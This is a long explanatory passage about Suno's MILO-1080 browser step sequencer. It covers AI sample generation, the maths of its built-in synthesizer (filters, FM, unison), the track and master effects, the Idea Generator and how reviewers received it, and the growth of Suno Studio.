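Although Suno made Bark for speech, the model could also produce music, background noise and simple sound effects. In its notes for developers, Suno (2023) wrote that Bark "doesn't see a difference between speech and music" in principle. It worked best for about 13 seconds at a time, and Suno warned that it could stray from the prompt in unexpected ways, with some results resembling people arguing at a baseball game, recorded with bad microphones. Bark showed that one model could make many types of sound without a separate design for each, an ability that a text-to-sample tool needs. However, its output was unreliable, and its 24 kHz sampling rate limited its use for drums because audio at that rate cannot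 contain frequencies above 12 kHz, where cymbals and hi-hats get much of their brightness.

Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, described the company's song models in similar terms in *Making Transformers Sing*, an early 2024 interview with Latent Space. He said Suno preferred transformers to diffusion and that its models repeatedly "predict the next tiny little bit of audio." Separate models learned to turn sound into tokens, in a way at least similar to open-source codecs. He called the choice of tokens and training data the biggest part of Suno's "secret sauce" but gave few details about either.

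He explained the reasons in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno’s Mikey Shulman*. Most music generators at the time could make only 10 or 12 seconds of audio. Suno wanted complete songs that told a story, so it chose autoregression and accepted worse sound. Shulman admitted that for a long time every competitor had crisper audio, and that anyone could recognise a Suno song within a second because it sounded bad. His argument, which was based on what he wanted from the product, is now somewhat dated, as Modrzejewski and colleagues describe diffusion systems that produce full-length songs in one go by compressing the audio much further.

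Shulman also said that Suno models music as a raw sound wave with 48,000 values per second, without building in any information about notes or instruments. He argued that a model limited to the 12 notes of Western music could never produce anything else. "Raw" is a little misleading, because in the same interview he credited Suno's early progress to compressing audio very efficiently, and in 2024 he had described converting it into tokens. Most plausibly, the models learn from recordings instead of scores but still generate a compressed version of the sound. He did not say which codec Suno uses now, and there is no evidence that it is still EnCodec.

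In both interviews, he described the models as fairly small. One reason in 2024 was that Suno had to generate music at least as fast as the user listened to it. Small models would also help a sequencer, because waiting a minute for each snare would interrupt the user's work.

### Getting one clean drum hit

A song model's great strength as a source of samples is its range. It learns from complete recordings, with no fixed list of instruments, so it can attempt a slammed car door or a drum that nobody has built. Shulman said in 2024 that some professionals were already using Suno to generate samples, although the company was not focusing on them at the time.

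A single hit still has requirements that a song does not. It needs to start immediately, because 20 milliseconds of silence at the start would make the drum 20 milliseconds late on every step. It should also contain no other sounds, fade out naturally and sound good on its own. In a song, other instruments and vocals can cover a slightly fuzzy snare, but the sequencer may repeat that snare hundreds of times in a sparse beat. Suno's old weakness in sound quality would matter more here than its skill with long structures, because a sample may last only half a second. Shulman was talking about earlier models, however, and Suno advertised clearer audio with v5 in 2025.

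Suno's training methods may also make samples sound more like songs. Shulman said the company collects data on which results users prefer and uses it to adjust its models through reinforcement learning. This suits songs better than single sounds, because people rarely listen to a lone kick drum for pleasure, and the best kick often depends on the rest of the beat. If most of the preferences concern complete songs, a model could learn that more music is usually better. That would fit Suno's warning about bongo loops that come with a full arrangement, though song-heavy training data could have the same effect.

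The alternative is to build in some knowledge of how drums work. *The Inverse Drum Machine* (2025) summarises the options. Percussion usually produces a broad range of frequencies and vibrations that die away quickly, so a program can simulate the physics of the instrument or add together pure tones, filtered noise and a sharp attack. One recent design uses a synthesizer for the tones and noise and a neural network to improve the attack. It can't make the sound of a car door, but it makes drum sounds reliably. Shulman's argument about the 12 notes is an argument against this trade-off, and it is strong for a company that wants to generate any song, but the narrower tool may well be better for a track that only needs a snare.

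*DOSE* (2025) is relevant to CLIP's problem with mixed audio because it generates a separate kick, snare and hi-hat from a full mix. It converts the mix into tokens, and a model generates the tokens for each clean hit. This avoids the usual steps of separating the drums and then searching for a moment when each one plays alone. To train the model, the researchers created 360,000 pairs of mixes and one-shots by programming drum tracks from known samples and adding other instruments, so they had the correct one-shots for every mix. Because each sound is newly generated, it resembles the drum in the song but may not match it exactly. A function like this in CLIP would let users get a snare sample from the loudest part of a chorus.

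*Break-the-Beat! Controllable MIDI-to-Drum Audio Synthesis* (2026), a paper by researchers at Sony, describes a model that generates whole drum loops. The model takes a MIDI drum pattern and a recording, then generates audio that follows the pattern and imitates the recording's sound. The researchers started with an existing text-to-audio diffusion model and trained it further on pairs of drum recordings. They report strong results for audio quality, how closely the hits followed the MIDI, and whether the beat stayed continuous. The approach would suit a sequencer. MILO-1080 repeats the same one-shot, while a model that generated the entire bar could make each hit slightly different, as a drummer would, but moving one hit would mean generating the bar again.

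The end of a loop also has to lead smoothly back to its beginning, or the listener hears a click or a jump on every pass. *DITTO* (2024) solves this for diffusion models without retraining them. The software generates a clip of up to six seconds and compares half a second of audio from each side of the join. It then adjusts the random noise that the model started from and generates the clip again, repeating until the two sections match. Moving the comparison point earlier in the clip produces a shorter loop. The method is slow because every adjustment requires another run of the model. Suno describes the loops in Sounds as seamless but does not explain how it makes them so.

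Text-to-audio models have become much faster. *MeanAudio* (2025) presents one that can generate a clip in a single step. On MusicCaps, a standard collection of music clips with written descriptions, it had a Fréchet distance of 11.82 with one step and 10.05 with 25, comparable to diffusion systems that often take hundreds. Fréchet distance measures how far generated clips are from real ones, so lower is better. More training data made a much larger difference than more steps. A version trained on less data scored 27.96 with one step.

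These scores don't measure the quality of a single snare sample, because the clips in MusicCaps are passages of music rather than isolated hits. The distance also depends on which software converts the clips into numbers and on how many clips the researchers use. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that a common version of the measure, the Fréchet Audio Distance, correlates only weakly with people's preferences for music. A better test for GEN, which nobody appears to have published, would ask producers to choose between its samples and recorded ones without knowing which were which.

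### Other tools that generate samples

Adobe's sound-effects generator is a close competitor to Sounds. The user types a description and can also record a voice performance to guide the effect's timing and energy, according to Adobe's *Writing effective text prompts for sound effects generation*. This helps because the rhythm of a stumbling drum fill is much easier to imitate than to describe. Replying to Oh.N8 (2026) in *Not showing credits to be used in Generate sound effects*, an Adobe community manager confirmed that each generation costs 10 credits and produces four variations of up to 30 seconds.

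Sogni Studio is closer to Suno's main product but can also make short loops. According to Sogni's *Creating Audio*, the user writes a prompt, adjusts a few musical controls and exports the result as a standard audio file. One of Sogni Studio's two model families, MiniMax Music 3, is autoregressive and can generate songs up to five minutes long. A dash in the table means the published descriptions discussed here don't include that information.

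| | MILO-1080's GEN | Suno Sounds | Adobe | Sogni Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, with optional tempo and key | Text, with optional voice recording | Text and musical controls |
| Result | Sample on a sequencer track | One-shot or loop | Sound effect | Short loop, instrumental or song |
| Versions per prompt | — | 2 | 4 | — |
| Maximum length | — | — | 30 seconds | 5 minutes for songs with MiniMax Music 3 |
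| Credits per prompt | — | — | 10 | — |

The credit prices would not be directly comparable even if Suno published its own, because each company sells credits on different terms. GEN's clearest advantage is that it puts the sound on a track, ready to play in a pattern, while users must first load a file from Adobe or Sogni into a sampler. Adobe's voice input gives more control over the sound itself than anything reported in MILO-1080.

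Google and Stability AI have also released models that generate music from text. *Live Music Models* (2025) compares Google's Magenta RealTime with Stability's Stable Audio Open and another model on 47-second clips. Google's model came closest to real music, but Stability's followed the prompts better. Google's researchers suggest their model scored lower on prompt-following because the test used CLAP, a model also used in training Stable Audio Open. The ranking may not carry over to single drum hits, since generating one is a very different task from generating 47 seconds of continuous music.

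### Which model makes the samples now

No source identifies the model GEN used at launch or the one it uses today. MILO-1080 came out shortly before v5.5, when v5 was Suno's newest song model. Suno's September announcement of v6 lists three models: v6 and v6-wild for paying users, and v6-mini for everyone. It doesn't mention MILO-1080 or Sounds.

If GEN used one of the song models available in March, Suno may since have moved it to v6, but if it used a separate model for short sounds, the release of v6 may not have affected it. The One Shot setting in Sounds could mean that Suno uses a specialised model, or that it adds an instruction to the prompt before sending it to a song model. The evidence does not favour either explanation.

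The uncertainty matters most to users who want the same sound again. A prompt that once made a good snare may produce something quite different with another model, and even the same model would probably not repeat it exactly. It is therefore worth trying to export a good sample as soon as it appears, using the solo method described earlier. CLIP plays existing audio, so a change of model should not affect it as long as the song stays in the user's library.

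## The built-in synthesizer and effects

In SYN mode, the synthesizer calculates each note when the sequencer reaches its step, so a user should hear a changed setting on the next note. MusicRadar describes the engine as subtractive, "a basic two-oscillator affair" with frequency modulation (FM) and a multimode filter. Wieduwilt also lists a low-frequency oscillator (LFO) and unison. RouteNote quotes a description of MILO-1080 as a "step sequencer and synth designer".

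None of these parts needs a trained model, and judging by its controls, SYN mode probably doesn't use one. Each part is a short calculation that electronic instruments have performed for decades, and neither reviewer describes anything in SYN mode beyond them. AudioKit Pro's *AudioKitSynthOne Guide* describes a conventional software synthesizer with very similar parts: two oscillators, an FM pair, a multimode filter, LFOs and effects. It also has a noise generator, the usual source of a synthetic hi-hat, but neither reviewer mentions one in MILO-1080. "Basic" is therefore a fair description, although Roland's SH-101, a classic hardware synthesizer with its own step sequencer, had only one main oscillator.

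### Filtering a bass note

An oscillator produces a repeating wave, and the wave's shape determines its tone. Paul Wiffen explains that subtractive synthesis starts with a wave that contains more harmonics than the user wants and filters some of them out. A common choice is the sawtooth, which rises steadily, drops suddenly and sounds like a bright buzz.

Suppose a step plays C2, a low bass note whose wave repeats 65.4 times a second (65.4 Hz). Some manufacturers number octaves differently and call this note C1. A sawtooth at this pitch is equivalent to the sum of pure tones, called harmonics, at whole multiples of 65.4 Hz (65.4, 130.8, 196.2 and so on). The nth harmonic has 1/n of the first one's amplitude, according to Gordon Reid's *An Introduction To Additive Synthesis*. About 305 harmonics fit below 20,000 Hz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing.

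A low-pass filter lets low frequencies through and weakens those above a chosen cutoff. With the cutoff at 500 Hz, the first seven harmonics, up to 458 Hz, come through largely intact. The filter weakens the eighth, at 523 Hz, but does not silence it, because the weakening begins gradually. Reason Studios' *Thor demystified 13* defines the cutoff as the point where the signal has already dropped by 3 decibels (dB), to about 71% of its amplitude.

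The filter's slope determines how quickly the rest fade. *Jim Aikin's Modular Synthesis for Beginners* (Aikin, 2019) gives 12 dB per octave for a two-pole filter and 24 dB for a four-pole filter. An octave is a doubling of frequency, and a 24 dB drop leaves about a sixteenth of the amplitude. Neither reviewer gives the slope of MILO-1080's filter, so the table assumes a standard four-pole design that multiplies each harmonic's amplitude by `1 / √(1 + (frequency / cutoff)^8)`. Amplitudes are percentages of the first harmonic's amplitude.

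| Harmonic | Frequency | No filter | Cutoff 1,000 Hz | Cutoff 500 Hz | Cutoff 250 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 Hz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 131 Hz | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 262 Hz | 25 | 25 | 24.9 | 16.0 |
| 7 | 458 Hz | 14.3 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 523 Hz | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1,047 Hz | 6.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Moving the cutoff changes the brightness but not the pitch, because the first harmonic stays at the same frequency. At 250 Hz, only three harmonics lie below the cutoff, and the bass is a dull, round thud. At 1,000 Hz there are 15, enough to give the note an edge that small speakers can reproduce. The filter's slope also affects the brightness. With a two-pole filter at 500 Hz, the 16th harmonic would keep 1.4% instead of 0.3%.

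"Multimode" means the user can switch the filter to other types. A high-pass filter at 500 Hz would instead cut the frequencies below that point, leaving a thin buzz with almost no bass. A band-pass filter keeps only a middle range of frequencies, and a notch filter removes one.

### Adding movement and width

A fixed setting soon sounds lifeless, and Reid argues that any unchanging tone resembles an organ, however complex its wave. A plucked string starts bright and darkens as it fades. Reid notes that a sawtooth can imitate this if the filter's cutoff falls during each note, following a curve called an envelope. Neither reviewer mentions envelopes in MILO-1080, though any synthesizer needs some way to start and end its notes.

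The LFO repeatedly raises and lowers another setting, using a wave too slow to hear as a pitch. At 120 beats per minute, a 2 Hz LFO could move the bass note's cutoff from 250 Hz to 1,000 Hz and back once per beat, producing the wobbling bass familiar from dubstep. Applied to pitch, the same wave creates vibrato. The published descriptions don't specify which settings MILO-1080's LFO can move or whether it follows the tempo.

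Unison plays several copies of a note with slightly different tunings. Two copies of C2 a tenth of a semitone apart differ by 0.38 Hz, so their first harmonics drift in and out of alignment every 2.6 seconds. Their eighth harmonics differ by 3 Hz, so they drift in and out of alignment three times a second. The combined drifting makes a thick, shimmering sound that suits chords and melodies. On a bass, however, the slow drift periodically cancels the lowest and most important part of the note, so unison works better there in small amounts.

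### Frequency modulation

With FM, one oscillator repeatedly raises and lowers the frequency of another. At a few cycles per second, this is vibrato. Once both oscillators run at audible frequencies, the listener hears new tones instead. Radio engineers already understood the mathematics when the composer John Chowning (1973), in *The Synthesis of Complex Audio Spectra by Means of Frequency Modulation*, showed how to make musical sounds with it. In its simplest form, the output at time t is:

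`sin(2πf_c t + I sin(2πf_m t))`

Here f_c is the frequency of the carrier, the oscillator that the listener hears, and f_m is the frequency of the modulator, which changes the carrier. The modulation index, I, sets the strength of the effect. If I is zero, the output is a pure tone at f_c. As I increases, energy moves from the carrier into sidebands, extra tones at f_c ± n·f_m, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bessel functions give the amplitude of each pair of sidebands.

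One of Chowning's examples is a 0.2-second drum-like sound with a 200 Hz carrier, a 280 Hz modulator and an index that peaks at 2. Some lower sidebands have negative frequencies, which sound the same as positive ones, so −80 Hz is heard as 80 Hz. The amplitudes below are percentages of the unmodulated carrier's amplitude.

| n | Lower sideband | Upper sideband | Amplitude of each at I = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
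| 0 (the carrier) | 200 Hz | 200 Hz | 22% |
| 1 | 80 Hz | 480 Hz | 58% |
| 2 | 360 Hz | 760 Hz | 35% |
| 3 | 640 Hz | 1,040 Hz | 13% |

These tones lack the even spacing of a sawtooth's harmonics, so the result sounds more like a struck object than a clear note. As the drum fades, the index falls and the sidebands disappear, leaving the plain 200 Hz tone. Chowning's bell uses the same two frequencies, but it starts with an index of 10 and rings for 15 seconds. When the carrier and modulator have the same frequency, the sidebands fall on whole multiples of that frequency. Chowning made a brass-like tone by setting both to 440 Hz and letting the index rise and fall with the loudness.

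This research led to the Yamaha DX7, one of the most successful synthesizers ever made. According to the textbook chapter *Principles of Audio-rate FM Synthesis*, the DX7 had no filters. MILO-1080 has both FM and a filter, so a user can build a harsh FM tone and then soften it. Presumably one of its two oscillators modulates the other. It would be worth checking whether the index can change during a note, because Chowning attributes much of FM's lively quality to that change. With a fixed index, his drum sound would clang until the note ended.

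### Effects on each track

Effects process a track's sound after its source has produced it, so they work on generated samples and song clips as well as the synthesizer. The user adds them with the "+ ADD EFFECT" button and can stack several on one track.

Wieduwilt's guide is inconsistent about the number of effects. The caption to his screenshot of the menu lists eight, but his text adds Auto Pan and twice gives the total as nine. Nine is probably right, since the last item in a menu can easily fall outside a screenshot.

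| Effect | What it does |
|---|---|
| EQ | Makes chosen frequency ranges louder or quieter |
| Filter | Removes frequencies on one side of a cutoff that the user can sweep |
| Compressor | Turns down the loudest moments, which evens out the hits |
| Delay | Repeats the sound as echoes |
| Distortion | Flattens or bends the wave, which adds harmonics and grit |
| Chorus | Adds slightly delayed copies with a constantly shifting delay |
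| Phaser | Sweeps a set of narrow gaps through the frequencies |
| Tremolo | Raises and lowers the volume repeatedly |
| Auto Pan | Moves the sound between the left and right speakers |

The order of effects can change the sound. If a user filters the C2 bass at 500 Hz and then distorts it, the distortion creates new harmonics above 500 Hz. Placing the Filter effect after the distortion removes most of them. Wieduwilt doesn't say whether users can rearrange effects after adding them.

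Reverb, which imitates the reflections of a room, is missing from both of Wieduwilt's lists. It is one of the most widely used effects in music production, and echoes from the delay are only a rough substitute. Someone who wants a drum to sound as if it were in a hall will probably have to add reverb later in a DAW. Wieduwilt also wrote that MILO-1080 had more effects than Suno Studio, but that comparison is out of date because Suno has since added a range of effects to Studio 2.0.

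### The master chain

The master effects process the combined mix of all 16 tracks. Wieduwilt gives the path as "MIX → CHO → OUT", where CHO stands for chorus. He also writes that users can stack master effects, so CHO is probably the effect loaded at the time rather than a fixed part of the path.

A chorus changes the tone because a sound and its delayed copy partly cancel each other. Reid, in *Of Filters & Phase Relationships*, gives the example of a 5-millisecond delay. For a 100 Hz tone, this is half a cycle, so the copy falls as the original rises and they cancel. For a 200 Hz tone, it is a full cycle, so they reinforce each other. A 100 Hz sawtooth loses all its odd-numbered harmonics this way and becomes a sawtooth an octave higher. In a chorus, the delay keeps changing, so the frequencies that cancel move up and down.

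Wieduwilt suggests four master chorus settings for "subtle width". A rate of 1.5 Hz makes the delay rise and fall three times in a two-second bar, and depth, set to 40%, controls how far it moves. Feedback of 30% returns part of the output to the input, strengthening the effect. A 50% mix combines the original and the delayed copy in equal parts.

The last setting may not be very subtle. Ignoring feedback, two equal signals can cancel completely, whereas a 20% mix leaves 60% of the full level where cancellation is greatest. A chorus on the master also affects the kick and bass, which most producers want to keep steady. Wieduwilt recommends the master chain for "glue and polish", but a gentle compressor usually does that better than a chorus, if MILO-1080 allows one there. The chorus would be more useful on a single melodic track.

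### Setting a control and writing a prompt

If the C2 bass is slightly too bright, a SYN user can lower the cutoff from 500 Hz to 400 Hz without changing anything else. A GEN user can add "darker" to the prompt, but generating again may also change the sample's attack, length or pitch. Once generated, a sample plays the same way every time. A sensible compromise is to generate a sample that is nearly right and then adjust it with the track's filter and EQ.

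SYN's pitch is also more dependable. It calculates each note's frequency, multiplying by about 1.059 for each semitone up, while a generated bass sample may be out of tune or contain more than one note. This supports Wieduwilt's advice to use SYN for basslines and for melodies that have to stay in key.

Synthesizer sounds are also easier to recreate outside MILO-1080 than generated sounds, which can move to a DAW only as audio. A bassline exported as MIDI loses its sound, but a user can get close to the original by choosing the same sawtooth wave and 500 Hz low-pass filter on almost any other synthesizer. An exact match is unlikely because filters differ slightly.

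A prompt does better with sounds that are hard to reduce to a few controls, such as the slammed car door. Reid points out that even flutes and trumpets contain noise besides their harmonics. But Chowning concluded that listeners care less about exactly how each harmonic changes than about how the harmonics evolve as a group, which is why a few numbers can produce a passable bell. A small synthesizer can therefore cover basses, simple drums and bells.

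The synthesizer also requires knowledge that a prompt does not. A beginner may want a "warmer" bass without knowing that this usually means lowering the cutoff. According to Suno's *The Wavetable Synth in Studio*, users of Suno Studio's wavetable synthesizer can describe a sound in words and then adjust the controls by hand. Neither reviewer found anything similar in MILO-1080's SYN mode.

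## The Idea Generator and the dispute over who makes the music

With GEN, CLIP and SYN, MILO-1080 supplies the sounds and the user decides when they play. The Idea Generator can also set when the sounds play. The user picks a style and a key, and the software fills up to ten patches with patterns. This feature leaves the user less to do than any other part of the instrument, and it drew the sharpest criticism in the early reviews.

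### Four patches of ambient dub

Wieduwilt shows the panel set to Ambient Dub in C natural minor. Ambient dub is slow, spacious electronic music with deep bass and long echoes borrowed from Jamaican dub. To fill four patches with it, the user would:

1. Open Ideas in the Tools & Generation panel.
2. Type the style into the search field, or go through the menu from Ambient to Ambient Dub.
3. Choose Beats, Melodies or Both. In this example, the user wants both.
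4. Set the key to C and the scale to Natural Minor.
5. Set the number of patches to four and click Generate.

Wieduwilt writes that this gives the user a full sketch in under a minute. He suggests generating four to six patches at once to have material for a verse, a chorus and a bridge. The user still has to repeat and arrange the patches to make a full-length song.

The scale limits which notes the melodies can use. C natural minor has seven of the 12 notes in an octave: C, D, E♭, F, G, A♭ and B♭. If each of 16 steps holds one of those notes or a rest, there are still 8^16 possible melodies, or about 281 trillion. All would be in key, but very few would sound like ambient dub, so the generator also needs information about the style, such as where the bass usually plays and how often a melody repeats.

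Suppose the first patch has a bass note, C, on step 1 and a short C minor chord (C, E♭ and G) on steps 5 and 13. The user can presumably edit these steps like any others, since neither Wieduwilt nor MusicRadar mentions a restriction. Deleting the chord on step 13 leaves more room for echoes if the user adds the Delay effect, while setting it to 50% probability removes it from about half the passes. Raising E♭ to E changes the chord from minor to major. The user can also give the track a different sound, such as a generated "dusty organ chord".

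It is unclear whether the Idea Generator sets the tempo, sounds and effects or only the notes. No one has reported whether running it again overwrites patches the user has edited, so saving a snapshot first would be sensible.

### Notes instead of audio

The Idea Generator appears to produce notes, while Suno's song generator produces audio. Wieduwilt describes tracks filled with step patterns. MusicRadar's editor tried the feature even though he could not generate sounds without paid credits. Any patterns he heard probably used existing sounds, from the synthesizer or a ready-made sample pack.

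The generated notes are separate from the sound that plays them, as in a MIDI file. An audio model would instead produce a chord, its tone and its echo together as one recording. This difference matters most when the user wants to change something.

| What the user wants | With generated notes | With generated audio |
|---|---|---|
| Move one chord | Move its step | Cut and rearrange the recording, or generate it again |
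| Change C minor to C major | Raise each E♭ to E | Use software that can find and shift single notes |
| Replace the organ with a synthesizer | Choose another sound for the track | Convert the audio to notes, or generate it again |
| Keep the exact tone and echo | Save the instrument and its settings | Save the audio file |

*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a case study of novice music producers, notes that generating MIDI from text gives more precise control over a piece's structure than generating audio directly. But dub, for example, depends so much on echo and texture that even a well-written MIDI pattern may sound nothing like dub when played with the wrong instrument.

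### How the software might choose the notes

Suno has not disclosed how the Idea Generator works. One simple method would be to write a few dozen bass lines, chord rhythms and drum beats for each style, then have the software combine them and shift the notes to the chosen key.

Rules with random numbers would give more variety. For example, a rule could always put C on step 1 of the bass line, then pick later notes from the scale, with C and G more likely than the others. Established music software already works this way. *Ableton Live 12 MIDI Generators* (Freke, 2024) describes five tools that write notes in Ableton Live, most of them "just pseudo-random generators" with no AI. MusicRadar's *Step it in, play it in* (2026) covers Programm, a 12-track hardware sequencer from Cre8audio that lets the player enter a pattern or generate one with an algorithm. Rules would also fit the word "procedural"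 in the description of MILO-1080 that RouteNote quotes, though it could just as easily refer to the probability settings.

The third possibility is a model trained on existing patterns. *MaskBeat* (2025) presents one for drums, trained on 30,000 loops from a commercial collection and a public archive of MIDI files. The model fills a grid of nine drums and 32 sixteenth-note steps, or two bars. The user can lock any hits and regenerate the rest. A "creativity" slider controls how often the model picks less likely hits.

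The researchers removed near-duplicates from the training data. They scored the similarity of two patterns by dividing the number of hits they share by the number of distinct hits across both, and set the limit at 0.85. Two bars of the pop beat contain 24 hits, so a copy with one hit moved shares 23 of 25 distinct hits and scores 0.92, and only one of the two versions would stay in the data. Without this step, the model might learn the most common beats too well and keep repeating them.

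*MIDI-GPT* (2025) describes a model that writes parts for several instruments, which is closer to what the Idea Generator does when the user chooses Both. Composers have used it on four albums. Its developers tested whether it produces original variations or copies its training data. The same question applies to the Idea Generator. If it has only a small library, two producers who choose Ambient Dub could get the same bass line.

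The available evidence does not show which method Suno used. The MusicRadar editor could apparently run the feature without paid credits, which suggests that it cost Suno little, but that would be true of all three methods, since each needs far less computing than generating audio. Suno's release notes show that by September 2026, six months after MILO-1080 came out, users could generate MIDI from a text request in Suno Studio, but no available evidence connects the two features.

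### What the reviewers reported

MusicRadar's editor "didn't have much luck" with the Idea Generator, though he didn't say which styles he tried or what went wrong. He also didn't see the point of it. If the instrument makes the music, he asked, "where's the fun in that?" He did enjoy the rest of MILO-1080, which he called "a fun little browser-based sequencer".

Wieduwilt recommends the Idea Generator as the fastest way to start a session. He gives precise instructions and says the patterns suit the chosen style, but he doesn't describe any of the music it made. He also has a commercial interest in AI music tools. His site, The AI Musicpreneur, charges toolmakers to promote their products to more than 2,000 music professionals through his newsletter, and it offers readers discount codes for several products. There is no evidence that Suno paid for the guide, but it is more reliable on how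 to use the Idea Generator than on the quality of the results.

The MusicRadar editor had his own doubts before he started. His article opens with the criticism that Suno's song generation is lazy and takes work from musicians, along with the record labels' objections to how the company trained its models. But he reports being disappointed, while Wieduwilt reports no particular success, so the little evidence there is is somewhat unfavorable to the feature. His disappointment is weak evidence because it comes from one person's unknown number of attempts, and it may partly reflect the sounds that the patterns played.

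Other reactions are even less informative about how well the Idea Generator works. Cross, who does not mention it, expects people to abuse AI in music "in a million different ways" but also thinks AI can be a useful tool. The songs in the "Friends with MILO" playlist may have been inspired by the name rather than made with the sequencer. Several of their descriptions present Milo as a friendly robot character, and one includes a request for a voice saying "hello, I am milo". Many of the songs have vocals, and their descriptions read like prompts for Suno's song generator.

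### A draft or a substitute

The MusicRadar editor's objection is most persuasive when applied to people who make music as a hobby. A producer with a deadline benefits from having a beat within a minute, but someone who programs drums for enjoyment gains nothing by finishing early. Users can still edit the patterns, though they may be tempted to leave a passable bass line as it is. Beginners would also miss out on practice, because putting the snare in the wrong place and hearing that the beat no longer works is a good way to learn what the snare does.

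*Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) helps explain why musicians might feel this way. The researchers studied musicians using Rhapsody Refiner, an AI tool that produces variations and depends on the user's ideas. Participants often regarded the finished song as theirs and stressed the effort they put into shaping it. One said they would "genuinely feel bad" passing off AI work as their own, and another liked that the tool "doesn't totally take charge". They were reluctant to use tools that create music for them.

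The researchers conclude that AI tools meant to support ownership should require effort from their users. The Idea Generator requires almost none until the patterns appear. However, the participants were discussing a different tool, so their comments cannot show how MILO-1080's users feel, especially those who rewrite most of what it generates. The researchers also acknowledge that some musicians do not care about ownership.

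The argument for the Idea Generator is that it produces a draft. Four empty patches contain 1,024 cells, and many people find it easier to improve something than to start from nothing. Producers already use drum loops and arpeggiators, which turn a held chord into a repeating melody. The MusicRadar editor himself called Euclidean and probabilistic sequencing "a nice touch", though both let the software decide which hits play. However, the user chooses a Euclidean rhythm for one track and hears what it does, while the Idea Generator's five settings determine the contents of up to ten patches, including how the bass, drums and melody fit together.

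*AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) offers some support for using generated music as a draft. Participants tried a text-to-music tool that makes loops, then filled in a questionnaire. They generally liked the idea of using the loops in their work, and many found them inspiring, but they had mixed opinions on how much control they had. The published percentages suggest that 15 of 17 participants considered AI-generated music suitable for helping with music production. The same number considered it suitable as background music for games and videos, where the person making the music may care more about speed than authorship.

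With 17 participants, one changed answer moves a result by almost six percentage points. Participants answered the questionnaire straight after the experiment, so it recorded first impressions and could not show whether they would still want the loops months later. The results also do not answer the MusicRadar editor's question about fun, because a person can find a loop inspiring without enjoying the work.

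The mixed views on control may matter less for the Idea Generator, because those participants were working with generated audio. *MusGU+* (2026) reviews earlier research and similarly reports that text-to-music systems let musicians explore ideas quickly, but that musicians struggle to control timing, arrangement and expressive detail through prompts. A step grid gives direct control over timing, and velocity settings give some control over expression. Arrangement is harder to control because each patch covers all 16 tracks. *MusGU+* also describes musicians using generative models as one component of a longer process, which is how Wieduwilt recommends using MILO-1080.

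An earlier version of MIDI-GPT is a closer comparison because it also generated editable notes. Researchers put it into a popular DAW and tested it with experienced composers, both hobbyists and professionals. *MIDI-GPT* reports "convincing results" for usability, user experience and willingness to adopt the technology. This shows that experienced musicians can accept generated notes in a program they already use, but not that they would like the Idea Generator's notes, which may come from a much simpler system.

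Suno's leaders also say that making music should be enjoyable and that users should feel the result is theirs. According to Sequoia Capital, 90% of Suno's daily users make something, and Shulman regards creating as the entertainment. Music Week's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support and AI chat bar* quotes Henry Phipps, who manages Suno Studio, describing the program as a way to reach "a finished work you can call your own". The two sides therefore disagree about what counts as making something. Many Suno users are content to describe a song and choose between two results, while the MusicRadar editor evidently enjoys working out the parts.

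The choice between Beats, Melodies and Both partly satisfies both sides. A guitarist who loves writing melodies but finds drum programming tedious can generate only the beats, and a drummer can generate only the melodies. The objection applies fully to someone who selects Both, fills all ten patches and exports the result unchanged, but hardly at all to someone who generates one beat, keeps the kick and replaces the rest. How well this works depends on how good the patterns are, since fixing a bad beat can take longer than entering twelve hits by hand.

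### Whether Suno now wants experienced producers

Kieron Donoghue told Music Ally, in remarks about MILO-1080 quoted by RouteNote, that "Suno is clearly saying, we're not just for beginners anymore". He thinks each new tool brings the company closer to being a full creative platform for musicians at every level.

RouteNote calls Donoghue a developer, which could suggest that he works for Suno, but he appears to be an outside observer. HITS Daily Double reports that he sold his company playlists.net to Warner Music, ran Warner's global playlist strategy and then founded a record label, Humble Angel Records. His SunoCharts prototype shows what an outside analytics service could offer if Suno opened an API, a way for other companies' software to use its data. Such a service would benefit if Suno became a platform, so he has some reason to hope that it does. He also warned that outsiders could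 use the data in ways that cause legal trouble and that an API is hard to close once people rely on it.

Much of MILO-1080 supports his reading. Velocity, swing and MIDI export are of little use to someone who only wants a finished song, and the exports are most useful to people who already have a DAW. RouteNote likewise thinks Suno is trying to keep users more involved in the creative process. The MusicRadar editor agrees about the direction but is less generous about the motive, describing a "subtle rebrand" by a company with a poor reputation among musicians. He doubts that MILO-1080 will win over any critics.

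The Idea Generator fits Donoghue's account less well. A beginner who knows the name of a style can click Generate without understanding any of the grid's controls, while an experienced producer is more likely to have a beat in mind already. Suno may have wanted both groups and included the Idea Generator to help people who would otherwise start with an empty grid. MILO-1080 is also weak evidence of a company-wide strategy, because Suno released it as an experiment and did not list it in its release notes. The money and staff Suno has put into Suno Studio are much better evidence that it wants producers as customers.

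## Suno Studio and the company's move into production software

Suno was already building production software when it released MILO-1080. In June 2025 it bought WavTool, a browser-based DAW that could separate stems, generate MIDI and take requests in a chat window. Suno Studio grew out of that purchase, according to Music Business Worldwide. Tech Jack Solutions dates Studio's release to 25 September 2025.

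| Date | Release | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | WavTool purchase | — |
| 25 September 2025 | Suno Studio | Multitrack timeline, generated parts, audio and MIDI export |
| Between September 2025 and February 2026 | Studio 1.1 | EQ for each track, loop recording |
| 6 February 2026 | Studio 1.2 | Warp markers, Remove FX, new time signatures |
| March 2026 | MILO-1080 | Separate step sequencer in Suno Labs |
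| 13 August 2026 | Studio 2.0 | MIDI tracks, synthesizer, chat bar, automation, new effects |
| September and early October 2026 | Studio update | More accurate audio from MIDI clips |
| 8 October 2026 | Studio update | Better detection of the first beat, stretching clips by dragging |
| Later in autumn 2026 | Studio update | Automatic stretching of added audio, fine pitch control |

The first Studio was mainly for generating and rearranging audio. A user could upload a guitar recording, generate drums for it and line the two up on a timeline. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* called Studio great for tuning up a song but not the reviewer's choice for composing. Studio had no MIDI tracks and only a limited prompt bar, so two of WavTool's main features did not return until August 2026.

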